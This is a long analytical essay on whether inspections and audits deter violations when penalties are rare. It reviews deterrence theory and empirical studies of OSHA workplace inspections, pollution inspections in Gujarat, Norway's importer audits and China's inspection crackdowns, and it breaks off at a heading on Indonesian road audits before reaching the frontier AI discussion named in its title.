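# Do inspections and audits work without credible penalties? Evidence from regulation and what it means for frontier AI

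## What is deterrence by monitoring, and why should it depend on penalties?

Monitoring is any outside check on whether a firm meets its obligations, such as a government inspection for safety or pollution, or a private audit against laws or standards. It gathers facts, and it may also deter violations, because a firm that expects to be checked, and expects consequences if it fails, has a reason to behave better beforehand. Economists who study law enforcement have long asked how much of this effect depends on the consequences. The same question now applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

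If an authority records that a paper mill has released more waste into a river than its permit allows but does nothing more, other mills may have little reason to spend money on staying within their own limits. Something close to this happened in the United States between 1988 and 1996. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills that had to report their own discharges every month and that inspectors visited about once a year. Ninety-nine mills broke their limits at least once, with violations in all 23 regulatory jurisdictions, but only eight of the 23 authorities fined any mill for a violation. A violation was therefore rather unlikely to lead to a fine, even though it was very likely to be discovered, since the study found no sign that mills falsified their reports.

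An inspection is a check by a public authority. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, by a private or public auditor. Both produce findings. The European Union Agency for Railways' entry *Audit findings*, which reproduces the international auditing guideline ISO 19011, defines these as the results of evaluating the collected evidence against the audit criteria. A finding is therefore only a report, and has no consequences for the firm until someone acts on it. A sanction is any harm the firm then suffers because of the finding. A penalty is a sanction under law, such as a fine or an order to stop operating. A non-legal consequence is a sanction imposed by customers, investors, insurers, staff or the public. Either kind of sanction is credible when the firm believes that it will follow a bad finding and will be large enough to matter.

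Deterrence also comes in two forms, depending on whose conduct changes. In a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, uses specific deterrence for the effect of a regulator's action on the firm that received it, and general deterrence for the effect on other firms. The question about the mill downstream concerns general deterrence. (Criminologists draw the line a little differently, between the threat of punishment and the experience of it.)

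### The compliance condition

The standard model of deterrence comes from two economists at the University of Chicago. Becker (1974, first published 1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders need not differ from other people in temperament, only in the costs and benefits they face. Stigler (1974, first published 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, defined the expected punishment, to a first approximation, as the probability of punishment times the punishment, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. Stigler grouped breaches of economic regulation with theft and smuggling as offences that people commit for income, and the model extends fairly easily to firms.

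For a firm under monitoring, the single probability breaks up into stages. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, makes the point about criminal justice, where the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction after arrest, and so on. Parker and Nielsen, in *Compliance*, a checklist of 14 questions for regulators, likewise ask separately about the risk of inspection, the risk that an inspection detects the violation, the risk of a sanction after detection, and the severity of that sanction. Put together, these give a condition. A firm complies if

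**cost of compliance ≤ chance of inspection × chance of detection × chance of a penalty × size of the penalty**

where each chance assumes that the step before it has happened. The right-hand side is the expected penalty.

Suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a firm $2 million. The chance of an inspection is 0.5, the chance that the inspector detects the missing safeguard is 0.8, the chance that a penalty follows is 0.1, and the fine is $5 million. The expected penalty is then $0.2 million, a tenth of what the firm saves. The table shows what different reforms would do.

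| Change | Inspection | Detection | Penalty | Fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $5m | $0.2m |
| Double the inspections | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $5m | $0.4m |
| Inspect every firm and miss nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | $5m | $0.5m |
| Make the penalty certain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | $5m | $2.0m |
| Raise the fine tenfold | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | $50m | $2.0m |
| Inspect every firm, miss nothing, never penalise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | $5m | $0 |

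If the regulator doubles inspections, the firm still gains $1.6 million by skipping the safeguard. Even perfect monitoring, with an inspector at every site who misses nothing, raises the expected penalty to only $0.5 million. Making the penalty certain once a violation is detected raises the expected penalty to $2 million, the break-even point, without any extra inspectors. If detected violations are never penalized, the expected penalty is zero however much the regulator spends on monitoring.

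Penalties matter most in this example only because their probability has the most room to rise. It can increase tenfold, while the probability of inspection can only double and the probability of detection can rise by a quarter. Even if every detected violation led to a fine, the expected penalty would be zero without inspections. Raising one factor also increases the effect of raising the others. One more percentage point of inspection adds $4,000 to the expected penalty when one in ten detected violations is penalised, and $40,000 when all of them are.

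A low maximum penalty weakens deterrence in much the same way as a low chance of punishment. Stigler listed the maximum penalties in American economic statutes of the time, including $25 for exporting grapes in improper baskets. However frequent the inspections, that fine would not deter an exporter who saved $30 per violation. Stigler also criticized how agencies accounted for their work. The Federal Trade Commission reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over fur and textile labelling, but it had no criterion for judging whether that was the right amount of enforcement. Its inspection count also covered only one of the four factors in deterrence.

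If deterrence depends only on the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty, a government can save money by inspecting very few firms and imposing very large fines on those it catches. Becker drew this conclusion for offenders who are indifferent to risk, since catching people uses up resources and a fine only transfers them. Stigler thought it overlooked the choice between small and large offences. A thief who loses a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000, and a firm that faces a ruinous fine for a paperwork error has little extra reason to prevent a toxic spill. In Becker's model, offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the probability of being caught than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, and offenders who dislike risk do the opposite. The figures in the table are therefore exact only for a firm that is indifferent to risk.

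These numbers must also be the firm's own estimates. Parker and Nielsen point out that heavy penalties make no difference to firms that have not heard of them or that think they are unlikely to be caught. Local regulators have wide discretion over whether to punish and how hard, so a mill cannot work out its risk from the law alone. Shimshack and Ward therefore assumed that each mill learns by watching what the regulator does. In their model, when a mill breaks the limit and pays nothing, the manager of the mill downstream has reason to lower his or her estimate of the third number in the product and, if compliance is expensive, to stop paying for it. A fine on the neighbour should have the opposite effect, and Shimshack and Ward found that it did.

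Nagin's review of research on crime concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people, and that the severity of the punishment matters much less. This does not show that detection alone is enough, because arrest itself harms the person arrested, who may lose friends, standing and work whatever the court decides. Nagin also discusses a randomised trial on collecting unpaid court fines, in which the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", which Nagin takes as a reminder that certainty deters only when it leads to something unpleasant, even if only mildly so.

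It is harder to say whether detection alone hurts a company the way arrest hurts a person. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* reports partial support for the certainty of detection as a predictor of compliance by nursing home managers, and none for the certainty or severity of sanctions. Many firms also comply where fines are rare and small. The deterrence condition alone cannot explain this, so it is best read as an account of one motive among several.

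### Two other ways monitoring can work

Monitoring can change a firm's conduct even when the expected penalty is zero. An inspector may tell managers about a problem they did not know they had and would want to fix, such as a worn machine guard that would cost far less to repair than the injuries it will cause. In that case, the left-hand side of the condition was smaller than the managers believed, or even negative, and they needed only the information. Parker (2000), in *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure*, a report for the OECD, gives three requirements for compliance: the firm must know and understand the rule, be willing to follow it, and be able to. The threat of a penalty can make a firm more willing to comply, but it does not help a firm that has misread the rule or does not know how to meet it.

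Survey results differ on how much ignorance of the rules affects compliance. Shimshack reports that Danish livestock farmers with a high awareness of the rules complied 28 percent more than those with a low awareness, although farmers who care about compliance may also be more likely to read the rules. *Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance*, by Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans, examined two Dutch regulatory laws and found that the benefits of breaking the rules, social norms and deterrence all helped to explain who complied, but knowledge did not. Its survey used a chance device to hide individual answers, so that people could admit to violations safely. Perhaps the results differ because some of the rules were more difficult than others. Shimshack cites a study of American hazardous-waste facilities in which those facing more complex regulations were more likely to break them, other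 things equal.

Monitoring can also inform outsiders, such as customers, lenders, insurers or neighbours, who can penalise the firm without going to court. The multiplication still applies, but its last two terms change. The chance of a penalty becomes the chance that outsiders hear of the finding and act on it, and the fine becomes whatever business or goodwill they withdraw. Shimshack describes work on American companies in which poor environmental performance went with lower market values, and in which firms whose share prices fell later released less toxic waste. In Indonesia, where formal regulation was largely absent, factories' pollution varied with the income and education of the people living around them. In Mexico, which had a more formal legal system, researchers found no significant direct influence from neighbours, and local pressure seemed to work mainly through the regulator.

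Outside pressure and legal penalties can therefore be hard to separate in practice. A modest fine, for example, may hurt a company mostly through the news coverage it gets. In a survey of regulated companies in Oregon, a substantial share of officials told the state's environmental agency that enforcement actions sent strong signals to people other than regulators.

### Telling the three channels apart

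All three channels predict that firms improve after monitoring, so improvement alone does not show which channel caused it. If the cause is deterrence, the effect should rise and fall with penalties even when the number of inspections stays the same. Some firms should act before an inspector arrives, and others after hearing that another firm was penalized. If managers are instead learning about their firm's faults, the change should come after the visit, at the inspected firm, and mostly on the points the inspector raised. A fine should add little, and firms without specialist staff should improve the most. Pressure from outsiders depends on publicity, so a finding should have much less effect if it is kept confidential.

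Comparing inspections that ended in a penalty with those that did not can mislead. Inspectors penalise firms where they find violations, and many inspections without a penalty found nothing for managers to fix. Deterrence could therefore explain a larger improvement after penalties, but so could managers learning what to fix. Regulators also send inspectors to the worst performers, which can make monitoring look less effective than it is. Shimshack explains that researchers reduce this second problem by relating a firm's conduct to inspections and fines in earlier periods.

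Changing the penalty while leaving inspections alone gives a cleaner comparison. One American rule change raised the potential fines for hazardous-waste violations ten- to twentyfold, and a study of 8,411 facilities, summarised by Shimshack, found that the probability of a violation fell by about 15 percent. Managers learn the same things from an inspection whether the fine is large or small, so this looks like deterrence. The response is small for such a large increase, but it is consistent with the model. In the worked example, a tenfold fine only just brings the firm to break-even, and a firm that thought a penalty even less likely would not change its behaviour. News of the higher fines may also have prompted some managers to check their own compliance. In interviews, many officials at chemical and electroplating firms described another company's fine more as a reminder to pay attention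 than as a threat.

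## Do safety inspections reduce injuries when no penalty follows?

Researchers have compared inspections with and without penalties most directly in workplace safety. Most of the evidence comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose inspectors can fine employers for hazards. In these studies, injuries tend to fall after an inspection that ends in a fine and hardly change after one that does not, but the fine may not be the cause of this difference.

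### Injuries after inspections with and without fines

Gray and Scholz (1993), in *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. They estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries at the plant by 22 percent over the next few years. In the working paper behind the article, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, they found no effect from inspections without penalties. OSHA's enforcement overall reduced injuries in the sample by only about 2 percent, because few plants received a penalty in any one year.

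Because OSHA targets dangerous workplaces, Gray and Scholz measured the change in each plant's injuries from one year to the next. They compared plants that OSHA had inspected that year or in the previous three years with plants it had not, and adjusted for industry and for changes in employment and working hours.

Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, applied the same model to later years. They estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by 19 percent in 1979–85, 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. The table uses their 2002 working paper, which has slightly different figures but also covers all inspections together. The changes in injuries are totals over four years.

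| Period | Plants | Share of inspections with a penalty | Injuries after an inspection with a penalty | Injuries after any inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–85 | 6,842 | 33% | −19% | −10% |
| 1987–91 | 14,386 | 69% | −12% | −5% (not significant) |
| 1992–98 | 8,161 | 63% | −1% (not significant) | +1% (not significant) |

Gray and Mendeloff estimated the effect of inspections without penalties separately and found no significant effect on injuries in any of the three periods. By the 1990s, they also found no significant effect from inspections with penalties, although nearly two-thirds of inspections still led to a penalty.

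Gray and Mendeloff could explain only part of this decline. Inspections had never reduced injuries that led to restricted duties rather than days off work, and the growth of that category accounts for about a third of the decline. Workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, had also become more expensive, which may have led firms to improve safety before they were inspected.

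A large effect reappeared in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012), a study of single-site Pennsylvania manufacturing firms with more than ten employees between 1998 and 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19 to 24 percent a year in the following two years. Inspections without penalties had no such effect, and neither did inspections of workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. Haviland and colleagues concluded that inspections had become more effective since the 1990s. That is possible, but the two studies also used different samples and injury data. Almost a third of Gray and Mendeloff's observations for 1992–98 came from plants with at least 500 employees, and their injury figures came from a government survey rather than compensation claims, which the Pennsylvania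 study used.

Some of the visits without penalties were only checks of injury records. For most of the first period, OSHA inspectors on planned visits to dangerous industries checked these records first. If the plant's injury rate was below the manufacturing average, they left without examining the workplace or imposing a penalty. Such a visit gave managers little to act on, so it is unsurprising that injuries stayed the same.

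The records check did not apply to inspections prompted by a worker's complaint. In 1979–85, injuries fell by about 4.3 percent a year after complaint inspections with penalties and by 3.3 percent after all complaint inspections, most of which ended without a penalty. The gap was much wider for planned inspections, with injuries falling by 4.3 percent after those with penalties and 1.6 percent after all of them. Some complaint inspections without penalties therefore probably reduced injuries, but the estimates for complaint inspections in later periods are too weak to confirm this.

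### Why fined and unfined workplaces differ

Even when inspectors examine the whole workplace, the employers they penalize differ from those they don't. In Gray and Mendeloff's data, inspections that imposed a penalty and inspections that found a serious violation overlapped by 95 to 99 percent.

Injuries could fall more in fined plants than in others even if fines had no effect on managers, because the fined plants are the ones with hazards to fix. Suppose an inspector visits 100 plants, each with ten injuries a year. In 50 of them, a machine lacks its guard, which causes two of the ten injuries. The inspector points this out and fines the plant, and the managers fit a guard only because they now know they need one. The other 50 plants have nothing to fix. Injuries then fall by 20 percent in the fined plants and stay the same in the others, which is close to what Haviland and colleagues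 found in Pennsylvania.

Chance can produce the same pattern. Injuries at a workplace vary from year to year, and a bad year may prompt an inspection. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, so the inspection is not necessarily the cause. OSHA's records checks probably made this problem worse in the early 1980s, because inspectors went on to a full inspection only where recorded injuries were high. But when Gray and Mendeloff allowed for this tendency in their model, their estimates hardly changed.

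Estimates can also understate the effect of inspections if OSHA tends to inspect plants where safety is already getting worse. Correcting for this raised the estimated effect of a penalised inspection from 15 to 22 percent in the first period. In the last period, the estimate rose from about 1 to about 7 percent, though only for 860 plants, nearly all of them large. These adjustments account for injuries that were already rising or unusually high, but they cannot separate the effect of a fine from the effect of learning about a missing guard.

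Gray and Scholz thought their results fitted a model of managerial attention better than one in which managers simply calculate expected penalties. Managers cannot watch every part of a business at once, and in Mendeloff and Gray's (2005) description of the model, an inspection that finds serious problems may surprise them. Scholz and Gray's *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance* cites as evidence that accidents responded differently to the probability of a penalty and to its amount. Under the compliance condition, a firm that is indifferent to risk should respond equally to both.

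*What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010) reports that some inspections led managers to take safety measures beyond what the standards required. It also found that citations over missing protective equipment prevented the most injuries, so the kind of hazard mattered too. If a fine works mainly by alerting managers to a problem, a serious finding without a fine might work almost as well, provided senior managers hear about it.

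### Inspections chosen by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 percent. Levine told Congress there was evidence that the effect lasted at least five years. The researchers counted injuries from compensation claims because inspectors often order employers to keep fuller injury logs, which can make inspections appear to increase injuries.

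The study was not quite a randomised trial. CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's clearinghouse for research on labour programmes, points out that the researchers did not have the list the agency drew its names from, so they picked comparison firms from the same industry and region. Some of those firms may have been on the agency's list for inspection but were never visited. The two groups had similar injury trends beforehand, and CLEAR rates the causal evidence as moderate.

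The 9.4 percent reduction in injuries is an average over all the randomly selected firms, whether or not they were fined. The average would be the same if every inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent, or if 47 percent of inspections ended in a penalty and reduced injuries by 20 percent while the rest had no effect. Comparing fined firms with unfined ones would not show which is true, because the agency randomised only the inspections, and the fined firms would again be the ones with more to fix.

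A larger federal programme has the same limitation. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and where a local office could not visit them all, software picked some at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent.

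Being on the random list had a smaller effect, about 3.5 percent. By the fourth year after the lottery, 22 percent of the selected workplaces had not been inspected under the programme, while 28 percent of the unselected ones had. The estimate of 9 percent adjusts for this. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the analysis that the researchers specified in advance. Selection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent across 13,251 workplaces, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the estimate for workplaces that were actually inspected was 4 percent. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the effect may be fairly small.

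Most of these federal inspections seem to have ended in a fine. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list. Being just above that rate raised the chance of an inspection by 22.7 percentage points and of a penalty by 15.4 points, so about two in three of the extra inspections led to a penalty. Inspections led to a 20 percent drop in the next calendar year's rate of injuries that kept people from their normal work, but Li and Singleton found no effect after that.

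Employers also got advice during these visits. According to the online appendix to Johnson and colleagues' study, the inspector walked through the workplace, then met the managers to discuss any violations and the strengths and weaknesses of their safety system. A citation followed a few weeks later, typically with a fine, which OSHA often reduced if the employer fixed the problem at once. Because the lottery assigned whole visits, the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the fine.

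Johnson and colleagues tested whether the threat of an inspection was enough to reduce injuries. Workplaces just above the cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below it. But among workplaces that inspectors never visited, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the next year. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and many managers may not have known that their risk had changed.

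*Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) studied the same programme and found no statistically significant impact in either a randomised comparison or a comparison around the cutoff. Peto and colleagues cautioned that their results limit the likely size of any benefit but do not prove there was none. A likely reason for the cutoff result is the small number of years it covered. According to Li and Singleton, Peto and colleagues used injury data collected only in 2007. When Li and Singleton restrict their own analysis to that year, their estimate also becomes small and insignificant.

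### How reviewers weigh the evidence

A literature review by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, found strong evidence that actual citations and penalties reduce injuries. Evidence on the threat of inspections and penalties was limited to mixed. A 2016 update screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. It again found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, but weaker evidence, rated limited to moderate, that inspections without penalties have no effect.

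Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 review of 23 studies, is more doubtful about both. It describes the effect of fines and penalties as uncertain and the quality of the evidence as low to very low. Penalties might reduce injuries in small firms in the short term, but not in the medium term. Two randomised trials covering 1,414 workplaces in total found no difference after a year, one in injuries and the other in physical overload. The review still concludes that inspections reduce injuries by 3 to 23 percent in the long term. In Li and Singleton's federal results, by contrast, the benefit appeared in the first year and then disappeared.

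These verdicts differ partly because the reviewers used different standards. The institute called evidence strong when at least three high-quality studies agreed. Cochrane marked down observational studies that did not account for other possible causes. Cochrane's caution seems the better guide to the effect of fines, since studies can agree because they share the same selection problem. Several of the American studies also share authors and methods. CLEAR's *OSHA Enforcement*, a list of ratings, puts both the three-period study and the Pennsylvania study in its lowest category for causal evidence.

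### Advisory visits

An advisory visit comes closer to monitoring without penalties, because the consultant looks for hazards, usually at the employer's request, and does not issue fines. Washington State conducts both inspections and advisory visits, and researchers there have used compensation claims to study them. Levine lists one such study, by Baggs, Silverstein and Foley, among those in which at least some inspections predicted fewer injuries. But CLEAR gives its lowest causal rating to a study of the state's inspections and consultations, so this work does little to show which kind of visit prevents more injuries.

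The main difficulty is that employers who ask for advice probably care more about safety than employers who wait for an inspector, so injuries might have fallen at their workplaces anyway. Requests for advice are also not completely separate from enforcement. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OSHA On-site Consultation Program* (2015) summarises an experiment in which letters telling employers that their injury rates were high led more of them to request a consultation. Some may have simply wanted to fix their hazards, while others may have wanted to fix them before an inspector came.

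### How much of the penalty effect survives

Inspections in the federal lottery reduced serious injuries by an average of 9 percent, which allows a rough estimate of the effect of an inspection with a penalty. If two-thirds of the inspections ended in a penalty and the rest had no effect, the penalised ones must have reduced injuries by about 13 percent. If the unpenalised inspections also helped, the figure is lower. Either way, it is below the 19 to 24 percent in Pennsylvania, although the two sets of workplaces differed.

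Even the 13 percent reflects the effect of the whole visit, including the inspector's advice and the discovery of the hazard, so the fine could account for most of it or almost none. To find out, an agency would have to vary fines at random among workplaces with the same violations, and none of these studies had such variation.

However, selection is unlikely to explain everything. In 1992–98, inspectors were still fining plants where they found serious violations, and injuries at those plants barely fell. If fixing hazards or recovering from a bad year always reduced injuries by a fifth, injuries should have fallen by that much then too. But those plants had also paid fines, so the result counts equally against the idea that penalties reliably make workplaces safer.

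The evidence that inspections without penalties do nothing is even weaker. It comes partly from visits where inspectors checked the injury records and went no further, and from workplaces where they found little to fix. Those employers also knew that OSHA could fine them on a later visit, and that kind of fine could be much larger if they left a known hazard in place. The studies therefore compare employers who were fined with employers who were not fined that time, all under an agency that could fine them.

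## What happens when inspections or audits increase but penalties do not?

Several experiments have increased inspections or audits without changing the penalties. Penalties were possible in all of them, so they measure the effect of extra monitoring when violators could be penalized but most probably won't be.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The most detailed of these experiments ran in the Indian state of Gujarat from 2009 to 2011. The state's environmental regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The sample was 960 plants in highly polluting industries, nearly half of them in textiles. The rules called for an inspection every year at small plants and every 90 days at medium-sized ones, but the board was short of staff and carried out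 about half of the required inspections.

Each morning, new teams of a serving engineer and a recently retired scientist received a random list of plants to visit. Their reports went to the usual officials, who decided what to do without knowing which plants were getting extra inspections. The experiment therefore changed the chance of an inspection but not how the board dealt with violations.

Duflo and colleagues report in their 2014 working paper on the experiment that inspections rose from 1.40 to 3.24 per plant per year. Over nearly two years, the extra inspections led to about 20 more citations per 100 plants, which more than doubled the citation rate, and 8 more formal warnings of closure, but only about four more closure orders, too few to distinguish from chance. The board was also hardly more likely to disconnect a plant's utilities or make it install equipment.

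Independent teams, mainly from local universities, then measured the plants' emissions. Among plants with the usual number of inspections, 61 percent of readings were within the legal limit. The extra inspections raised this by 3.6 percentage points, a result just short of statistical significance. Average pollution fell slightly, but that could also be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from plants that moved from just above the limit to just below it, and the share of readings above twice the limit hardly changed.

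Nobody told the plants about the increase in inspections, and they noticed only part of it. Plants with extra inspections recalled an average of 0.71 more visits in 2010 than the other plants, less than half the true difference. This may explain some of the weak response, since deterrence depends on a firm's own estimate of its risk. Shortly before the final survey, the board also sent some randomly chosen plants a letter reminding them of their legal obligations. Duflo and colleagues report in the supplement to the published article that the letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance.

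### Harsh penalties for a few plants

The board could order a polluting plant to close at once and tell the utility to disconnect its water and electricity. The typical closure lasted 24 days. The working paper estimates that such a penalty cost a plant $40,000 to $54,000, or around $30,000 if some plants can clean up more cheaply than others. Both estimates are higher than the average cost of pollution-control equipment, which was about $17,000.

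A case could take months. Inspectors visited one plant in September 2008, and the board ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but after two more visits the board closed it again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board let it reopen in June.

Most cases ended much sooner. In 87 percent of cases, the board did nothing after the first inspection. It issued a warning next in 9.5 percent and a penalty in 2.2 percent. Officials largely reserved the costly penalties for plants with readings at least five times the limit. When a plant had ignored the board for several rounds, the chance of a penalty at the next step was 31 percent with a reading that high, compared with 14.5 percent if inspectors had taken no reading. Pande and Ryan (2023), two of the researchers, describe the result as "large, infrequent penalties".

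The extra inspections found hardly any more of these extreme polluters. In the first year, the inspections roughly doubled the number of plants that the board caught above the limit. But 35 plants with extra inspections had a reading more than five times the limit, compared with 33 of the other plants.

This kept the expected penalty from rising as much as inspections did. In the working paper, penalties came to about $620 per inspection for plants with extra inspections and $960 for the others. Multiplying by the number of inspections gives roughly $2,000 and $1,300 per plant per year, so penalties rose by only about 50 percent while inspections rose by 131 percent. Even that increase in penalties may be due to chance, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how often the board penalised them.

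### Poor targeting or missing penalties?

Duflo and colleagues attribute the weak result to how plants were chosen for inspection. When the board made its own choices, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and may have visited the ones it thought dirtiest ten times. It seems to have chosen fairly well, since the plants that did worst in the researchers' own survey received more inspections the following year, even though the researchers never showed the board those readings. Extra visits to random plants added little because inspectors already knew most of the worst offenders. In describing their replication data, Duflo and colleagues write that the weak effects are "not due to a lack of sanctions", because the board often penalised extreme violators.

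But the random inspections did find about twice as many violators as usual. These violators were unlikely to be penalized only because the board let most violators off. Had it fined every plant it caught above the limit, the same visits would have produced roughly twice as many fined plants. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' plain-language account in Microeconomic Insights, comes close to saying this when it explains that an average plant would escape a penalty even if inspectors came every day. For that plant, the chance of a penalty after detection is close to zero.

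A shortage of penalties is only part of the explanation, because the choice of plants to inspect also matters. The researchers estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The penalties are the same in both cases, so a regulator can apparently achieve more with them by choosing better where to inspect. A reform of private environmental audits, which the researchers tested on some of the same plants, also fits the targeting explanation. It made auditors more accountable to the board and reduced pollution, mainly at the dirtiest plants, perhaps because the board learned about extreme polluters it had missed.

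The two explanations therefore apply to different plants. Ordinary violators had little to fear from an inspection, and most of the extreme ones were already being inspected.

The estimate of three times as much reduction comes from a structural model, a mathematical description of how the board and the plants make decisions, which the researchers fitted to the data. In the model, the board sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and spreads a limited number of inspections so as to reduce pollution as much as possible. Most plants already have pollution-control equipment and must decide whether to pay to run it. A plant runs it if

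**cost of running the equipment < expected inspections × reduction in the expected penalty per inspection**

The last term covers everything that may follow an inspection, including warnings, repeat visits and closure. This is the same compliance condition as before, except that it now depends on how much of the expected penalty the plant can avoid by cleaning up. Inspections do the most good where that amount is large. The experiment helps to estimate the model because it changed the number of inspections for reasons unrelated to how much a plant polluted.

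According to the model, running the equipment cuts a plant's pollution by about half, and the expected penalty rises steeply as a plant crosses the legal limit and more slowly after that. This would explain why the plants that responded were mostly close to the limit. But it seems somewhat inconsistent with the claim that an average plant would never face a penalty. Part of the reason may be that the model also includes the disruption and possible bribes that repeat inspections bring, which can cost a plant money even if the board never closes it.

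Even so, the board has poor information. Its signal is estimated to capture only about 2 percent of the variation in pollution that a plant's recorded characteristics leave unexplained. Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring technology would greatly reduce emissions. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes an ongoing test of a similar idea, in which researchers are giving inspectors hourly emissions data on 297 firms to see whether this changes which firms they inspect and how much those firms pollute.

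The comparison between targeted and random inspections holds the board's penalties fixed, so it cannot show what smaller, more certain fines would achieve. The researchers still recommend such fines. They compare the present system to impounding the car of one in every hundred drivers caught speeding, in practice only those driving 100 miles an hour. They think better information would let the government impose milder but more reliable penalties, such as a tax on emissions.

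### Announcing more audits in Norway

Plants in Gujarat had to work out for themselves that inspections had become more frequent, but Norway's environmental agency told firms directly. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) studied about 2,000 firms that imported manufactured goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The goods were likely to contain hazardous substances, but the agency had hardly enforced the rules on them before 2007. The agency then sent randomly selected firms a letter saying that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police.

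A few months later, the agency audited a random sample of importers, some of which had received the letter. It found violations at 41 percent of the firms that had received the letter and 33 percent of the others. This is the opposite of a deterrent effect, but the difference is not statistically significant and nearly disappears after adjusting for firm type and year.

Going through an audit had a much larger effect. The agency also chose at random which firms to audit again, so Telle could compare firms audited the year before with firms facing their first audit. The agency found violations at 26 percent of the previously audited firms and 41 percent of the others. A visit from an official reduced the chance of a violation the next year by 28 percentage points. A self-audit, in which the firm filled in the agency's form and posted it back, reduced it by 12 points.

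Telle attributes both results to how the agency treated violators. It normally began with a warning letter that set a deadline for fixing the violation, and only firms that failed to respond adequately faced formal sanctions. The maximum criminal penalty was 15 years in prison, but the agency rarely referred cases for prosecution. A firm that expects a second chance loses nothing by waiting until the agency catches it, and may even prefer not to learn the rules. After an audit and a warning, it has used up that chance and has a reason to comply.

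This argument is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the warnings did not vary. Some firms may have ignored the letter or doubted it. The risk it announced was also modest. The agency carried out 534 audits over the whole study, about one a year for every 11 firms, and nearly four in five were self-audits. Although the agency assigned the type of audit at random, official visits found violations at 54 percent of firms and self-audits at only 30 percent. A firm could therefore expect to avoid an official visit and, if it had to audit itself, had a fair chance of keeping a violation hidden.

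Learning could also explain why the audits worked. Telle notes that auditors try to teach firms about the rules and about technical solutions, and even filling in the form might alert a manager to a rule. Telle thinks that detection alone clearly would not have produced such a large effect, and that a sanction or the threat of one was plausibly needed. But these importers had faced almost no enforcement before, so many of them probably had a lot to learn.

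Fewer violations do not always mean less pollution. In an earlier Norwegian study, Telle found that a higher chance of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions. Telle discusses whether the regulator's policy could create incentives for this pattern.

### China's month-long crackdowns

In 2016 and 2017, China's central government sent teams of environmental inspectors from city to city, usually for a month at a time. Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, matched the dates of these visits to frequent measurements of pollution at coal power plants. Sulfur dioxide concentrations fell by an average of 25 to 27 percent while the inspectors were in the city and returned to their earlier levels after they left.

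Karplus and Wu's later estimates are a little more favourable. During the visit, sulfur dioxide at plants in inspected cities was 25 to 52 percent lower than at plants in cities still waiting for inspection. It then reverted by 54 to 62 percent on average, so some of the improvement may have lasted.

These campaigns were crackdowns on enforcement, so plant managers and local officials probably expected harsher punishment during that month as well as closer scrutiny. Plants responded quickly, which suggests they could cut pollution whenever they had a strong enough reason. If managers had mainly been learning how to comply, they would have kept that knowledge after the inspectors left, and pollution should have stayed down.

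Karplus and Wu found that pollution rebounded earlier at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city. Local regulators may have less power over a plant whose owner outranks them. The campaign also let citizens file complaints against polluting plants, but Karplus and Wu found that this did not make the improvement last longer.

### Auditing village roads in Indonesia

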